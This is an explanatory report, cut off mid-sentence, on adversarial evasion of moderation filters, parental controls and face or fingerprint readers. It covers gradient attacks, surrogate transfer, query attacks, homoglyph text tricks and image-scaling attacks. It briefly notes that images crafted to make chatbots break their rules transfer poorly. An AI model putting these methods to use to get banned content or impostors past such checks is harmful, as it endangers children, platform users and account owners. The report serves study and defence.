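# Disguised inputs that evade content filters, parental controls and biometric authentication

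## What is attacked, and what "availability" means here

Many online services and devices use software to decide automatically what to let through. A moderation filter checks the pictures, videos and text that people upload to a platform. A parental control checks what a child's device is about to display. A face or fingerprint reader checks whether the person holding a phone or standing at a border gate is the person on record. Most of these systems now use machine learning. Engineers train a model on many labelled examples, and the trained model then rates new inputs. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that the trained model misclassifies it. Adversarial machine learning is the field that studies these attacks and other ways of exploiting learned models.

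### A score and a threshold

Each of the four systems reduces its input to a number and compares it with a threshold. A moderation filter scores an upload for every banned category, such as nudity or threats, and the platform removes the upload when a score reaches the threshold. Some filters instead look for copies of known images. They compute a perceptual hash, a short code that stays nearly the same when someone slightly changes the picture, and measure how far it differs from the codes on a list. Parental controls work similarly on the child's device or the home network, often with a stricter threshold for younger children. A face reader turns the camera image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face, and measures how close it is to the one stored when the owner enrolled. A fingerprint reader typically computes a match score by comparing the points where ridges end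 or fork with those of a stored print.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes how one such system, the email filter SpamBayes, works. SpamBayes gives each word a spam score based on how often the word appeared in spam and in ordinary mail. It combines the scores of all the words in a message into one number and compares that number with two thresholds. It labels messages above the upper threshold as spam, those below the lower threshold as ordinary mail, and those in between as "unsure". A moderation filter that sends doubtful posts to a human moderator has the same structure.

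A filter gives each input x a score s(x) and blocks x when s(x) ≥ t, where t is the threshold. Unless the scores separate harmful from harmless inputs perfectly, the filter misses some harmful inputs and blocks some harmless ones. With a lower t, the filter misses fewer harmful inputs but blocks more harmless ones, so the operator has to choose a balance. An evader leaves t unchanged and looks for an altered input x′ that still serves the purpose of x but has s(x′) < t.

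The usual names for errors cause some confusion because a high score means opposite things in a filter and in a biometric reader. A "positive" is something harmful to a filter, but a match to a face reader. A banned image that slips past a filter is therefore a false negative, while an impostor who gets past a face reader is a false positive. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) accordingly gives attacks that induce false positives in face recognition as an example of harm to the integrity of authentication. Attackers can push a biometric score either way. *Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification* (2019) covers both genuine signatures altered so that the system rejects them as forgeries and forgeries altered so that it accepts them. For faces, the two directions are called dodging (not being recognised as oneself) and impersonation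 (being recognised as a chosen other person).

A threshold also makes the attacker's job easier. Papernot and colleagues point out that a detector may raise an alarm only when its confidence exceeds a set value, so reducing the confidence can be enough. Suppose a filter blocks pictures that score 0.8 or more for nudity. Altering a picture so that its score drops from 0.9 to 0.7 gets it published, even though nudity is still the model's most likely label.

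### Evasion attacks and adversarial examples

The altered input in an evasion attack is called an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) likens such inputs to "optical illusions for machines". Neither definition mentions a human viewer, but the NIST text adds that people still recognise an altered image as what it was. This condition matters for filters because anyone can get a banned picture past one by painting it black. Here, an adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model errs while people still see much the same thing.

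Researchers define "much the same" with a perturbation budget, the largest change they allow. A common budget for images is 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that researchers commonly regard changes within this limit as imperceptible. The budget makes experiments comparable, but real uploaders can exceed it and change a picture visibly if their audience will tolerate it.

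What an experiment can show depends heavily on how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including, in NIST's definition, its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing beyond the model's answers. NIST calls the cases in between "gray-box". White-box attacks test a system against the worst case, while Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, since they need only the interface that ordinary users have. An attacker without access to the model can also craft an example against a surrogate model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also succeeds against the hidden target.

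Which of the two settings applies depends partly on whether the model runs on a server or on a device. A platform's moderation filter normally runs on the company's own machines. A parental control or a phone's face reader may run on a device the attacker holds, and Papernot and colleagues note that reverse engineering may recover the internals of models that companies ship to smartphones. Even when the model is hidden, an attacker learns something from every answer by seeing whether a post stays up or a phone opens. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) relays advice from cryptography that anyone assessing such a system should assume as little as possible to be secret.

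Experimenters usually summarise an attack by its attack success rate, which is the share of correctly judged inputs that the model misjudges once they are altered. The rate excludes inputs that the model misjudged before the attack. Suppose a filter catches 500 of 1,000 banned images, and alteration gets 100 of those 500 past it. The attack success rate is 20 per cent, but if the 500 images that the filter originally missed still get through, it now misses 600 of the 1,000.

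### Attackers and the people who must still recognise the input

The attacker of a moderation filter is the uploader, who wants an audience. Viewers must still be able to see the nudity or read the threat, which limits the disguise far more than any cap that laboratory experiments set on changes to an input. Spammers face the same limit. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) observe in *The security of machine learning* that an obfuscated advertisement may sell less. Further disguise may therefore become unprofitable at some point.

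With a parental control, the child is often both attacker and viewer, and a child who wants to watch a film may tolerate a good deal of damage to the picture. A publisher can also disguise content, altering a page to avoid an "adult" rating before any child sees it. The parent relies on the control but may be in another room and see neither the original nor the altered version.

An impostor at an unattended face or fingerprint reader can present an input that would look absurd to a person, as long as its score clears the threshold. If a guard or a crowd is watching, the disguise must also avoid attracting attention, which is why researchers have worked on inconspicuous ones such as printed spectacle frames. Someone dodging a camera may also want friends to still recognise their face.

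In all these cases, there are easier methods than disguising an input. According to *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, a reasonable attacker will probably prefer a method that doesn't target the model if it is easier. For example, a child who knows a parent's password can get past parental controls without an adversarial example.

### Two axes and four cells

Computer security traditionally sorts harm into breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability. For a database, the last two are easy to tell apart because integrity fails when someone tampers with the records, and availability fails when authorized users cannot access them. They are harder to tell apart for a learned model, because a wrong answer is a corrupted output and can also be a failure of service.

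Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, proposed the scheme that later work builds on. Their running example was a detector of intrusions into a computer network. One axis separates "causative" attacks, which influence training, from "exploratory" attacks, which leave training alone and probe or exploit the finished model. The other separates integrity from availability. An integrity attack gets intrusions classed as normal. An availability attack produces so many errors, of both kinds, that the system becomes "effectively unusable". (A further axis records whether the attacker cares about one particular input or about any that will do.) The 2010 article illustrates the cells with a spam filter, and its scenarios carry over to a moderation filter with small changes:

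| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack on training** | An uploader posts harmless material that resembles a planned banned post. The platform retrains its filter on this material, and the filter later passes the banned post. | An attacker packs ordinary words and images into posts that the platform will label as banned. After retraining, the filter blocks ordinary posts. |
| **Attack on the finished model** | An uploader alters a banned image until its score falls below the threshold. | An attacker submits large numbers of images that are slow to process, and everybody else's posts wait. |

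The lower left cell is evasion. Huang and colleagues placed most known real-world attacks on spam filters there. In these attacks, spammers either obscured the words that marked a message as spam or added words typical of ordinary mail.

Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, demonstrated the attack in the upper right cell in experiments on SpamBayes. An attacker who controlled 1 per cent of the training messages could make the filter unusable. The motive may be the same as for evading the filter, which is to deliver advertisements, because a user who keeps losing legitimate mail is likely to switch the filter off. Huang and colleagues also imagine a merchant who wants a competitor's orders to be lost in the spam folder.

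For years the lower right cell was nearly empty. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues found few attacks of this kind on the learning part of a system, and suspected that anyone who wanted to deny service without touching the training data had easier ways to do so. They did foresee that an attacker could send many pictures to exploit the overhead of spam filters that analysed images, which took much longer than filters that read text. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) still described attacks in this cell as possible in some applications but of no current interest.

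In an energy-latency attack, the attacker crafts an input, often called a sponge example, that makes the model consume as much energy or time as possible. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) traces the effect to the number of arithmetic operations and memory accesses that an input triggers. Many of a network's internal values are normally zero, and suitable hardware saves work by skipping them. A sponge example produces fewer zeros, so the hardware has to do more work. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) reports that the first attacks increased energy use and delay roughly thirtyfold in language models whose internals the attackers knew. They also made a commercial translation service spend several seconds on a single input that would normally take about a millisecond. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) showed that attackers can plant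 the same weakness during training, even if they control only a few of the model's updates.

A sponge example of the original kind keeps its predicted class, so a moderation filter would still classify it correctly, but late. The effect on safety would then depend on what the platform does when its filter falls behind. Holding posts back makes honest users wait, while publishing them unchecked lets banned material through even if it isn't disguised.

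The scheme does not define "availability" consistently. The 2006 definition counts both harmful inputs that the filter misses and harmless ones that it blocks. In 2010 the same group described denial of service, usually caused by the filter wrongly blocking harmless inputs. Huang and colleagues used both wordings in one article. The choice matters for evasion because a filter that misses nearly every harmful input has lost availability under the 2006 definition, but not under the 2010 one, since it denies nobody service.

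### Where NIST puts evasion, and what poisoning researchers mean

The NIST taxonomy, which is meant to give the field a common vocabulary, classifies evasion as an integrity violation. Vassilev and colleagues define this as forcing a system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce the predictions that the attacker wants. They call the other category availability breakdown, which is deliberate interference that disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the service. An attacker can cause it by poisoning, which corrupts the data or updates from which the model learns, or by an energy-latency attack on the finished model.

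The NIST definitions differ from the older scheme in how they treat a harmless picture that someone has altered so that a filter blocks it. Under the 2010 article's scheme, this would be an availability attack, because legitimate material fails to get through. Under the NIST definitions, a single such picture looks more like evasion, and so an integrity violation, because the attacker has chosen the output and everyone else can still use the service.

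NIST classes poisoning as an availability breakdown if it ruins the model across the board, and as an integrity violation if it causes errors only on inputs the attacker has picked. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, object to such overlap, noting that model poisoning alone has three different identification numbers in the NIST index. They prefer to classify attacks by technique and list the possible impacts separately. This is useful in practice because "evasion" then refers to what the attacker does, whatever harm results. Like NIST, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) places adversarial examples under integrity, and denial of service and resource exhaustion under availability, but it gives data poisoning as an example of an integrity attack.

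Much of the poisoning literature uses "availability attack" in a narrower sense. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) describes a "data availability attack" as one that adds small changes to training data so that the resulting network fails on test data. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) is entirely about poisoning. Liu and colleagues give "availability attacks" as another name for unlearnable examples, which are pictures that their owner has altered to make them useless for training. In one of their experiments, a standard image network trained on clean pictures classified 92 per cent of the test pictures correctly. The same kind of network, trained on pictures altered within the budget of 8 in 255, classified only 13 per cent correctly, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing among the ten classes.

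Searching for "availability attack" will therefore turn up papers with slightly altered images and familiar perturbation budgets that have nothing to do with getting past a filter. Even the roles may be swapped. In the paper by Liu and colleagues, the "defender" is the person who alters the pictures, perhaps an artist or someone posting family photographs, and the "attacker" is the company that scrapes them to train a model.

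### Evasion as an availability attack in the loose sense

There is still a case for calling the evasion of a filter an availability attack. A parent installs a control for protection, and if disguised material routinely gets past it, that protection is no longer available, however promptly the software responds. Papernot and colleagues lend this reading some support. They hold that availability is "ill defined" for a model on its own but makes sense for the whole system around it, and they describe an availability attack as preventing access to an asset, which may be an action that the model's output triggers. Blocking is such an action. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) goes further and gives the example of an availability attack that floods a system with wrongly classified objects until it becomes unreliable.

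The argument works better for a flood than for a single picture. One disguised image leaves the filter working on everything else, and the uploader has good reason to want that, since an operator who notices a general failure will repair or replace the filter. The problem with merging the terms is even clearer with biometric readers. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) calls it an integrity violation when the adversary gains access to what the classifier protects, and an availability violation when legitimate users lose access to it. An impostor who opens a stranger's phone has therefore committed an integrity violation, while someone who causes the reader to reject the phone's owner has committed an availability violation. The two attacks push the score in opposite directions, so an operator who moves the threshold to stop one makes the other easier.

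This report uses "evasion attack" to mean altering an input to a finished, deployed model so that the model misjudges it. Getting a banned image past a filter in this way is an integrity violation. "Poisoning" means corrupting what a model learns from. "Availability attack" means making a system unusable for its legitimate users, whether by poisoning, by exhausting its computing time or by causing it to block harmless material on a large scale. When a work on unlearnable data uses "availability attack" in its own sense, the report adds the word "poisoning" next to the phrase.

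## How a small change reverses a decision

To get an altered picture past a filter, an evader has to search among the possible small changes to the original, which are far too numerous to try one by one. An evader who has a copy of the filter's model can use calculus to shorten the search. Without the model, the evader has to rely on weaker methods.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

As before, s(x) is the harmfulness score of a picture x. Let δ be a list of changes, one for each pixel. The attacker wants to

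minimise s(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖∞, the L-infinity norm, is the largest change to any single pixel, and ε is the perturbation budget. Every pixel may change by up to ε. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the common budget of 8 levels in 255 is an ε of about 0.031. The altered brightness must also stay between 0 and 1.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) writes the same problem as maximising a loss L(θ, x + δ, y), where θ is the model's learned parameters. The loss measures how wrong the model's output is when the correct label is y. For a harmful picture, the loss rises as the harmfulness score falls, so both versions lead to the same altered picture.

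In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) prefer to push the score as far past the threshold as the limit on changes to the input allows, rather than look for the smallest change that crosses it. An example well past the threshold is more likely to also work on a model that differs from the attacker's own.

The L-infinity limit is convenient, but it is a crude measure of what people notice. Brightening a whole photograph by 0.03 reaches the limit, though hardly anyone would see the change. Adding one black dot to a white wall exceeds the limit without spoiling the picture. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) lists measures intended to be closer to human judgement, such as structural similarity, which compares two pictures by brightness, contrast and structure.

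### A filter with 10,000 weights

A very simple filter shows where the weakness comes from. It reads a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels as 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1. It multiplies each number by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, then adds up the results and a constant to get a score s. The formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into an estimated probability that the picture is harmful. The filter blocks the picture when p is at least 0.5, that is, when s is at least 0.

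Suppose a banned picture scores +2, so that p is 0.88. Suppose also that the attacker may change each pixel by 0.03, and that no pixel is too close to black or white to change by that much. Darkening a positively weighted pixel by 0.03 lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003, and so does brightening a negatively weighted one. One such change makes no practical difference, but 10,000 of them lower the score by 3, from +2 to −1. The estimated probability of harm falls to 0.27, and the filter lets the picture through. Even changes of 0.02 per pixel, about 5 levels in 255, would bring the score down to the threshold.

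Random changes of the same size barely change the score. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel gets brighter or darker by 0.03, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The score typically moves by only √10,000 × 0.0003 = 0.03. A random pattern would need about 67 times its typical effect to reach the threshold. A filter can therefore cope well with a noisy camera and still fail against a deliberate change that is no larger than the noise.

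*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general form of this argument. If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, changing each input by up to ε can shift the score by as much as εmn. If m stays the same, the shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no single pixel changes by more than before. However, a model with more inputs may well have smaller weights. In the toy filter, where all the weights are equally large, an aligned change shifts the score about √n times as much as random noise does, whatever the size of the weights. For a picture of a million pixels, that is about a thousand times as much.

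The effect is just as large in a real linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6 per cent of them. When they made the most damaging change to each image that an ε of 0.25 allows, the model misclassified 99 per cent. That ε is eight times the usual one for photographs, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people could still read them easily.

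### Following the gradient

In a neural network, no pixel has a fixed weight, because the effect of each pixel depends on the others. But the network does have a slope at every picture. The gradient ∇s(x) lists, for each pixel, how fast the score would rise if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. Close to x, the network behaves roughly like a linear filter that has these slopes as its weights, so the attacker can reuse the earlier calculation:

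x′ = x − ε · sign(∇s(x)).

The sign function turns each slope into +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction that lowers the score. This is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced with a plus instead of a minus because they were raising the loss. The method computes the gradient only once, using the same efficient procedure that engineers use to train networks.

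With an ε of 0.25, the gradient method made one network misjudge 89.4 per cent of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in the wrong answers. On small colour photographs, an ε of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87 per cent. The method also changed a large photograph classifier's answer with an ε of 0.007, which is less than two levels in 255. Networks trained on randomly noised digits still misjudged between 86 and 90 per cent of the digits altered by the method, so training on random noise gave almost no protection.

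One large step relies on slopes that hold only near the starting point. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recalculates the slopes each time:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ − α · sign(∇s(xₖ))).

The step size α is smaller than ε. After each step, the projection Π moves any pixel that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. The altered picture can therefore keep changing while staying within the budget.

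This procedure is not guaranteed in general to find the worst change. A neural network's score has many dips, and a downhill search may end in a shallow one. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures. The searches ended at many different altered pictures, but the final losses were close together and none was exceptionally high. They concluded that attacks using only gradients are unlikely to do much better than this procedure, but conceded that isolated, much worse changes could exist that such searches don't find.

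### Steering an embedding

Training a good image model from scratch is expensive, so many systems start with an existing encoder that turns each picture into an embedding. A small classifier then uses only the embedding. Some encoders, such as the widely used CLIP, handle both pictures and text, and give a photograph of a dog an embedding similar to that of the words "a dog".

An attacker can aim at the embedding and ignore the filter's score. Let f be the encoder and z a harmless target, such as a picture of a toy. The attacker now wants to

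minimise 1 − cos(f(x + δ), f(z)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The gradient methods work as before, with the cosine in place of the score. People still see the original picture, but every system that relies on the encoder receives an embedding similar to that of a toy.

In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) steered images towards texts and sounds towards images, showing that the target need not be a picture. With full access to two open encoders and ordinary limits on how much they altered each input, they succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time in classification tests. One reason is that such encoders place a photograph only moderately close to its own description, and the attack can bring an altered picture closer to a false description than real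 photographs are to true ones.

The attacker doesn't need to know what the embedding is for, because the same altered picture can mislead a nudity filter, a search engine and a captioning program if they share an encoder. Success depends on more than closeness to the target. Pictures and texts tend to occupy different regions of the shared space, and *GapAttack* (2026) examines how an example's position between these regions affects its success when its closeness to the target stays the same.

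Similar calculations apply to face recognition systems. An attacker can impersonate a victim by moving the embedding of their own face closer to the victim's stored embedding, or dodge recognition by moving it away from their own stored embedding.

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, found that pictures with prominent writing were harder to disguise with embedding attacks, probably because current models read text well. For photographs of medicine boxes, they had to raise the maximum change to each pixel value from 8 to 32 levels out of 255. Even changes of 4 or 8 levels sometimes left faint features in high-resolution pictures, and an attentive viewer might notice them.

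### Transfer from a surrogate

All of these methods need the model's gradient, which a platform doesn't publish, so an outsider has to calculate the change on a surrogate. In the toy filter, transfer depends on how many weights have the same sign in both models. Suppose the platform's filter also has 10,000 weights of +0.01 or −0.01 and gives the banned picture +2, but its weights match the surrogate's signs for only 90 per cent of the pixels. The attacker's change lowers the score at 9,000 pixels and raises it at 1,000, so the total shift is 8,000 × 0.0003 = 2.4. The score falls to −0.4 and the picture gets through. With 75 per cent agreement, the shift is 1.5, the score stays at +0.5, and the filter blocks the picture, because the attack needs agreement on more than five pixels in six.

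For curved models the same reasoning holds approximately. If the attacker moves a total distance d along the surrogate's gradient, the target's score changes by about

d × ‖g‖ × cos θ,

where ‖g‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. Demontis and colleagues identified both as causes of transfer. A target with large gradients is easy to move, and a surrogate whose gradient points in a similar direction moves it efficiently. They added a property of the surrogate, which is how much its loss varies when it learns from different data. A very irregular surrogate can lead the search into a dip that exists only in that model, which is why simpler surrogates often worked better. They confirmed the pattern on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces.

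Attacking several surrogates at once reduces the dependence on any one of them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, used between 1 and 64 image classifiers as surrogates and tried to make other classifiers report a chosen wrong object. The success rate followed

success rate = a × log T + C,

where T is the number of surrogates and a and C depend on the target. Each doubling of T therefore added roughly the same number of percentage points. This can't continue indefinitely, since no rate exceeds 100 per cent. Their accompanying theorem assumes that surrogates and targets are independent draws from one population of models, and they acknowledge that theirs were not, so the evidence for the formula is the experiment. Adding models also requires some care. When they simply averaged the gradients of many surrogates, the gradients increasingly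 cancelled, much like the random changes in the toy example, and the search stalled.

The choice of surrogate also affects how well a change works on other models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that surrogates hardened by training on adversarial examples produce changes that work on a wider range of models, because these surrogates respond more to general features of the object and less to their own peculiarities. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended models by how well they resisted direct attack and found that this ranking did not predict how well attacks transferred from them. These results are compatible, since switching from an ordinary surrogate to a hardened one may help even if choosing the most resistant one brings no further benefit.

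Some attacks barely transfer from one network to another. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) distinguish changes to a model's input from changes to its internal representation. They imagine two networks that give identical answers to every input but store information differently inside. Any altered picture that misleads one must therefore mislead the other. But a change made directly to the internal numbers of one network may not mislead the other when applied there. If the second network's representation is a random rotation of the first's and consists of 512 numbers, the change has on average about 3.5 per cent of its original effect, and is as likely to push the answer in the opposite direction as in the original one.

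They tested the idea on ten image classifiers of the same design that differed only in their random starting values. Changes to the pixels worked on unseen networks about as well as on the attacked ones, or slightly less well, while changes to internal layers mostly failed to transfer. This helps explain why pictures meant to make a chatbot break its rules have often failed on other chatbots, since the language model inside a chatbot receives a picture as a change to its internal numbers. Pictures that only disguise their content, which is all that evading a filter requires, transfer better. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues attribute this to low-level visual representations that different models share.

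### Learning from the target's answers

An attacker without a good surrogate can experiment on the target by submitting altered versions and watching the answers. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes such an attacker as having a query budget, a maximum number of submissions. The paper also notes that attacks are generally stronger when they can use a score returned by the service rather than only its decision.

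An attacker who can see the scores can estimate the slope. If u is a small pattern of changes, the difference s(x + u) − s(x) shows whether adding u helps. Against the toy filter, 10,001 submissions, one for the original and one for each pixel, would reveal every weight exactly. Attackers save submissions by changing many pixels at once. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes two common approaches. One combines the score differences from several patterns into an estimate of the gradient. The other tries random changes and keeps each one that lowers the score of the correct answer, without estimating the gradient.

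If the service returns only "blocked" or "allowed", most small changes have no visible effect. Changing one pixel of the toy picture by 0.03 alters the estimated probability of harm by about 0.00003, which is too little to change the decision. *Blacklight* (2020) describes an attack that gets around this by starting with a picture changed so heavily that the model already misjudges it. The attacker then reduces the change bit by bit, keeping each reduction only if the model still misjudges the picture. The search ends with a picture close to the original but still just on the wrong side of the threshold.

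The approaches also combine well. Zhang, Jha and colleagues started with an example made on surrogate models, then improved it by querying the hidden encoder, which spared them a search from scratch.

### Why adversarial examples exist

The toy filter is vulnerable because it adds up many small contributions. Researchers still dispute whether this also explains the behaviour of large neural networks, and Gorton and Lewis (2025) note in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that no explanation is widely accepted.

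Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. Their evidence included the success of their one-step method and the fact that wrong answers persisted over a wide range of step sizes, so adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than isolated points. They also compared a deep network with a simple linear classifier on examples made for the deep network. When both were wrong, the two gave the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. With a strongly non-linear model instead, the agreement was 54.3 per cent. The non-linear model still made many mistakes on altered digits, but its average confidence in them was only 1.2 per cent.

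Taken literally, the linear explanation is wrong. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and the explanation requires a picture and its altered version to lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they usually lie on different pieces, with more joins along the attack's direction than along a random one. Small aligned changes can still add up across several pieces, but the slope changes along the way, which is presumably why recalculating it at each step makes the attack stronger.

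In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute a model's vulnerability to small changes to features in its training data. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if this average stays above zero even after the worst change an attacker is allowed to make. Some features are useful but not robust, and these may be faint textures that people ignore. A model trained only for accuracy tends to rely on them because they help predict the label, but an attacker can reverse them without changing what people see.

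The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether the features that small changes exploit carry real information. The researchers altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary network mistook it for another class, then labelled it with that wrong class. To a person, the labels looked wrong, with dogs labelled as cats and ships as birds. The researchers trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels. On a standard set of small photographs with ten classes, it got 63.3 per cent right, where guessing would give 10 per cent. A network trained on the original data got 95.3 per cent.

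A second version of the experiment guarded against the possibility that traces of visible features had leaked into the wrong labels. All images of a given class received the same wrong label, so anything the network learned from visible shapes would lead it to wrong answers in the test. It still got 43.7 per cent right, and the small changes made by the attack were the only clues to the correct answers.

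If the fragile features are in the data, different models trained on similar data will learn many of the same ones, which would explain why examples that fool one model can also fool another. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the mislabelled pictures, the types that learned most from them were also misled most often by examples transferred from the original network. Keeping a filter secret would therefore give a platform limited protection, because an attacker with similar data can train a model with similar weaknesses.

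Critics have narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a truly useful feature should also help a model learn good general representations, and that fragile features are less useful than ordinary image features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that exploit fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular trained model. Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged that adversarial examples may have other causes, and cited some that were built so that they neither transferred to other models nor taught a new network anything. The mislabelling experiment therefore shows that fragile features are one source of adversarial examples, but not that they are the only one.

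A newer explanation is that networks store features in superposition, meaning they represent more features than they have internal dimensions. The directions for different features then can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. A normal picture activates only a few features, so this interference stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features, each in the direction that disturbs the same target, and the disturbances add up as the pixels did in the toy filter.

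Gorton and Lewis tested this in small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they changed the data so that the networks used more superposition, vulnerability generally rose, though it dipped markedly when features were arranged in opposite pairs. When they trained the networks to resist attack, superposition fell. In a real image classifier they could test only one of these effects, and only indirectly, because nobody can yet measure or control superposition there. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

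These explanations may describe different parts of the same process. Elimadi (2026) proposes in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that a network trained to resist attack drops its fragile features and needs less superposition because it has fewer features to store. The linear account explains how small effects add up, whether they start in pixels or in stored features.

### Disguising text

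None of this carries over directly to text, because every change to a text replaces, adds or removes a whole character or word. A pixel can become 1 per cent darker, but no letter is 1 per cent of the way from "a" to "b". The limit on the attacker is therefore a set of permitted texts, those that readers still understand in the same way, rather than a number like ε.

A writer can also disguise a word with characters that look alike. The Latin letter "a" and its Cyrillic counterpart look the same in most typefaces, but computers store them as different codes. Suppose a simple word-based filter gives a threatening message a score of +2, to which one violent word contributes +3. If the writer replaces a letter in that word with its look-alike, the word no longer matches any in the filter's vocabulary, so it contributes nothing and the score falls to −1. The decision reverses, as in the picture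 example, but because of a single large change to the filter's input instead of 10,000 tiny ones. Newer language models break an unfamiliar word into fragments and may still recover its meaning from the context.

A writer can reword a message with slang, a euphemism or a roundabout description while keeping its meaning, then test which version gets past the filter. An attacker can use gradients to identify promising replacements, but still has to test them because there are no intermediate steps between one word and another.

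A model works with lists of numbers, and an attacker may easily calculate a list that would mislead it. But that list may not correspond to any real text, or the text may have lost its meaning. Quiring (2021) studied this problem in *On the Security of Machine Learning Beyond the Feature Space* and demonstrated a solution on a system that identifies programmers by their coding style. He rewrote programs through a series of transformations that kept their function, and the system misattributed most of them. Rewording a post works similarly, except that no compiler can check whether the meaning is preserved.

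### A different picture after resizing

Image models usually accept only one fairly small size, so software shrinks each upload first. Quiring also examined attacks on this step. These attacks work regardless of the model or its training data, because the shrinking changes the picture before the model receives it.

Suppose a photograph has 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and the model takes images of 100 by 100. The simplest way to shrink the photograph is to keep one pixel from each block of 10 by 10. The small version then depends on only 10,000 of the million original pixels, and someone who changes those pixels can decide what it shows. The other 99 per cent are unchanged, so a person looking at the full-size photograph notices at most some fine speckling. The model may therefore score a landscape when a moderator looking at the full-size version would see a banned picture.

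This attack far exceeds the L-infinity limit, since individual pixels may go from black to white, but it can be hard to see because the changed pixels are few and scattered. Quiring traced the attack to the scaling method and developed defences on that basis. Engineers can remove the cause by having the software average all the pixels in each block, so that the one altered pixel counts for only a hundredth of the result. No comparably simple repair exists for the weaknesses in the models themselves.

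### From a known weakness to a working attack

If an attacker has a copy of the model, one successful example proves that the model has a weakness. The calculation proves that the toy filter can be beaten with a budget of 0.03. Similarly, an altered picture that scores below the threshold proves that a neural network can be beaten. A failed search is much weaker evidence that a model has no weakness, because a better search might have succeeded.

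It is harder to predict whether an attack will work on a system whose internals are hidden, because the approximate formula for transfer depends on the length and direction of the target's gradient, and an outsider knows neither. The platform may also resize or compress the picture, combine several models, or send doubtful cases to a moderator. Theory can explain why an attack might transfer and which surrogates are promising, but only a test on the actual service can show whether it works.

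The mathematics does not show how many people will attempt these attacks. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples have remained mostly a curiosity for over a decade, and that cruder tricks often achieve the same result. They argue that this is changing where the disguise has to be subtle, and note that attackers can test variants privately until one works.

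## How disguising an input differs from poisoning a model

An attacker can get a banned picture past a filter either by disguising the picture or by poisoning the data the filter's model learns from, in which case the attacker may never alter the picture. The filter's operator has to fix these two failures differently.

### A problem inside a problem

In the notation used earlier, the evader wants to

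maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The model's parameters θ are fixed, so the evader only has to search for δ. A poisoner has to choose changes δᵢ to many training examples xᵢ before the model exists. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, write this as a nested problem. The poisoner wants to

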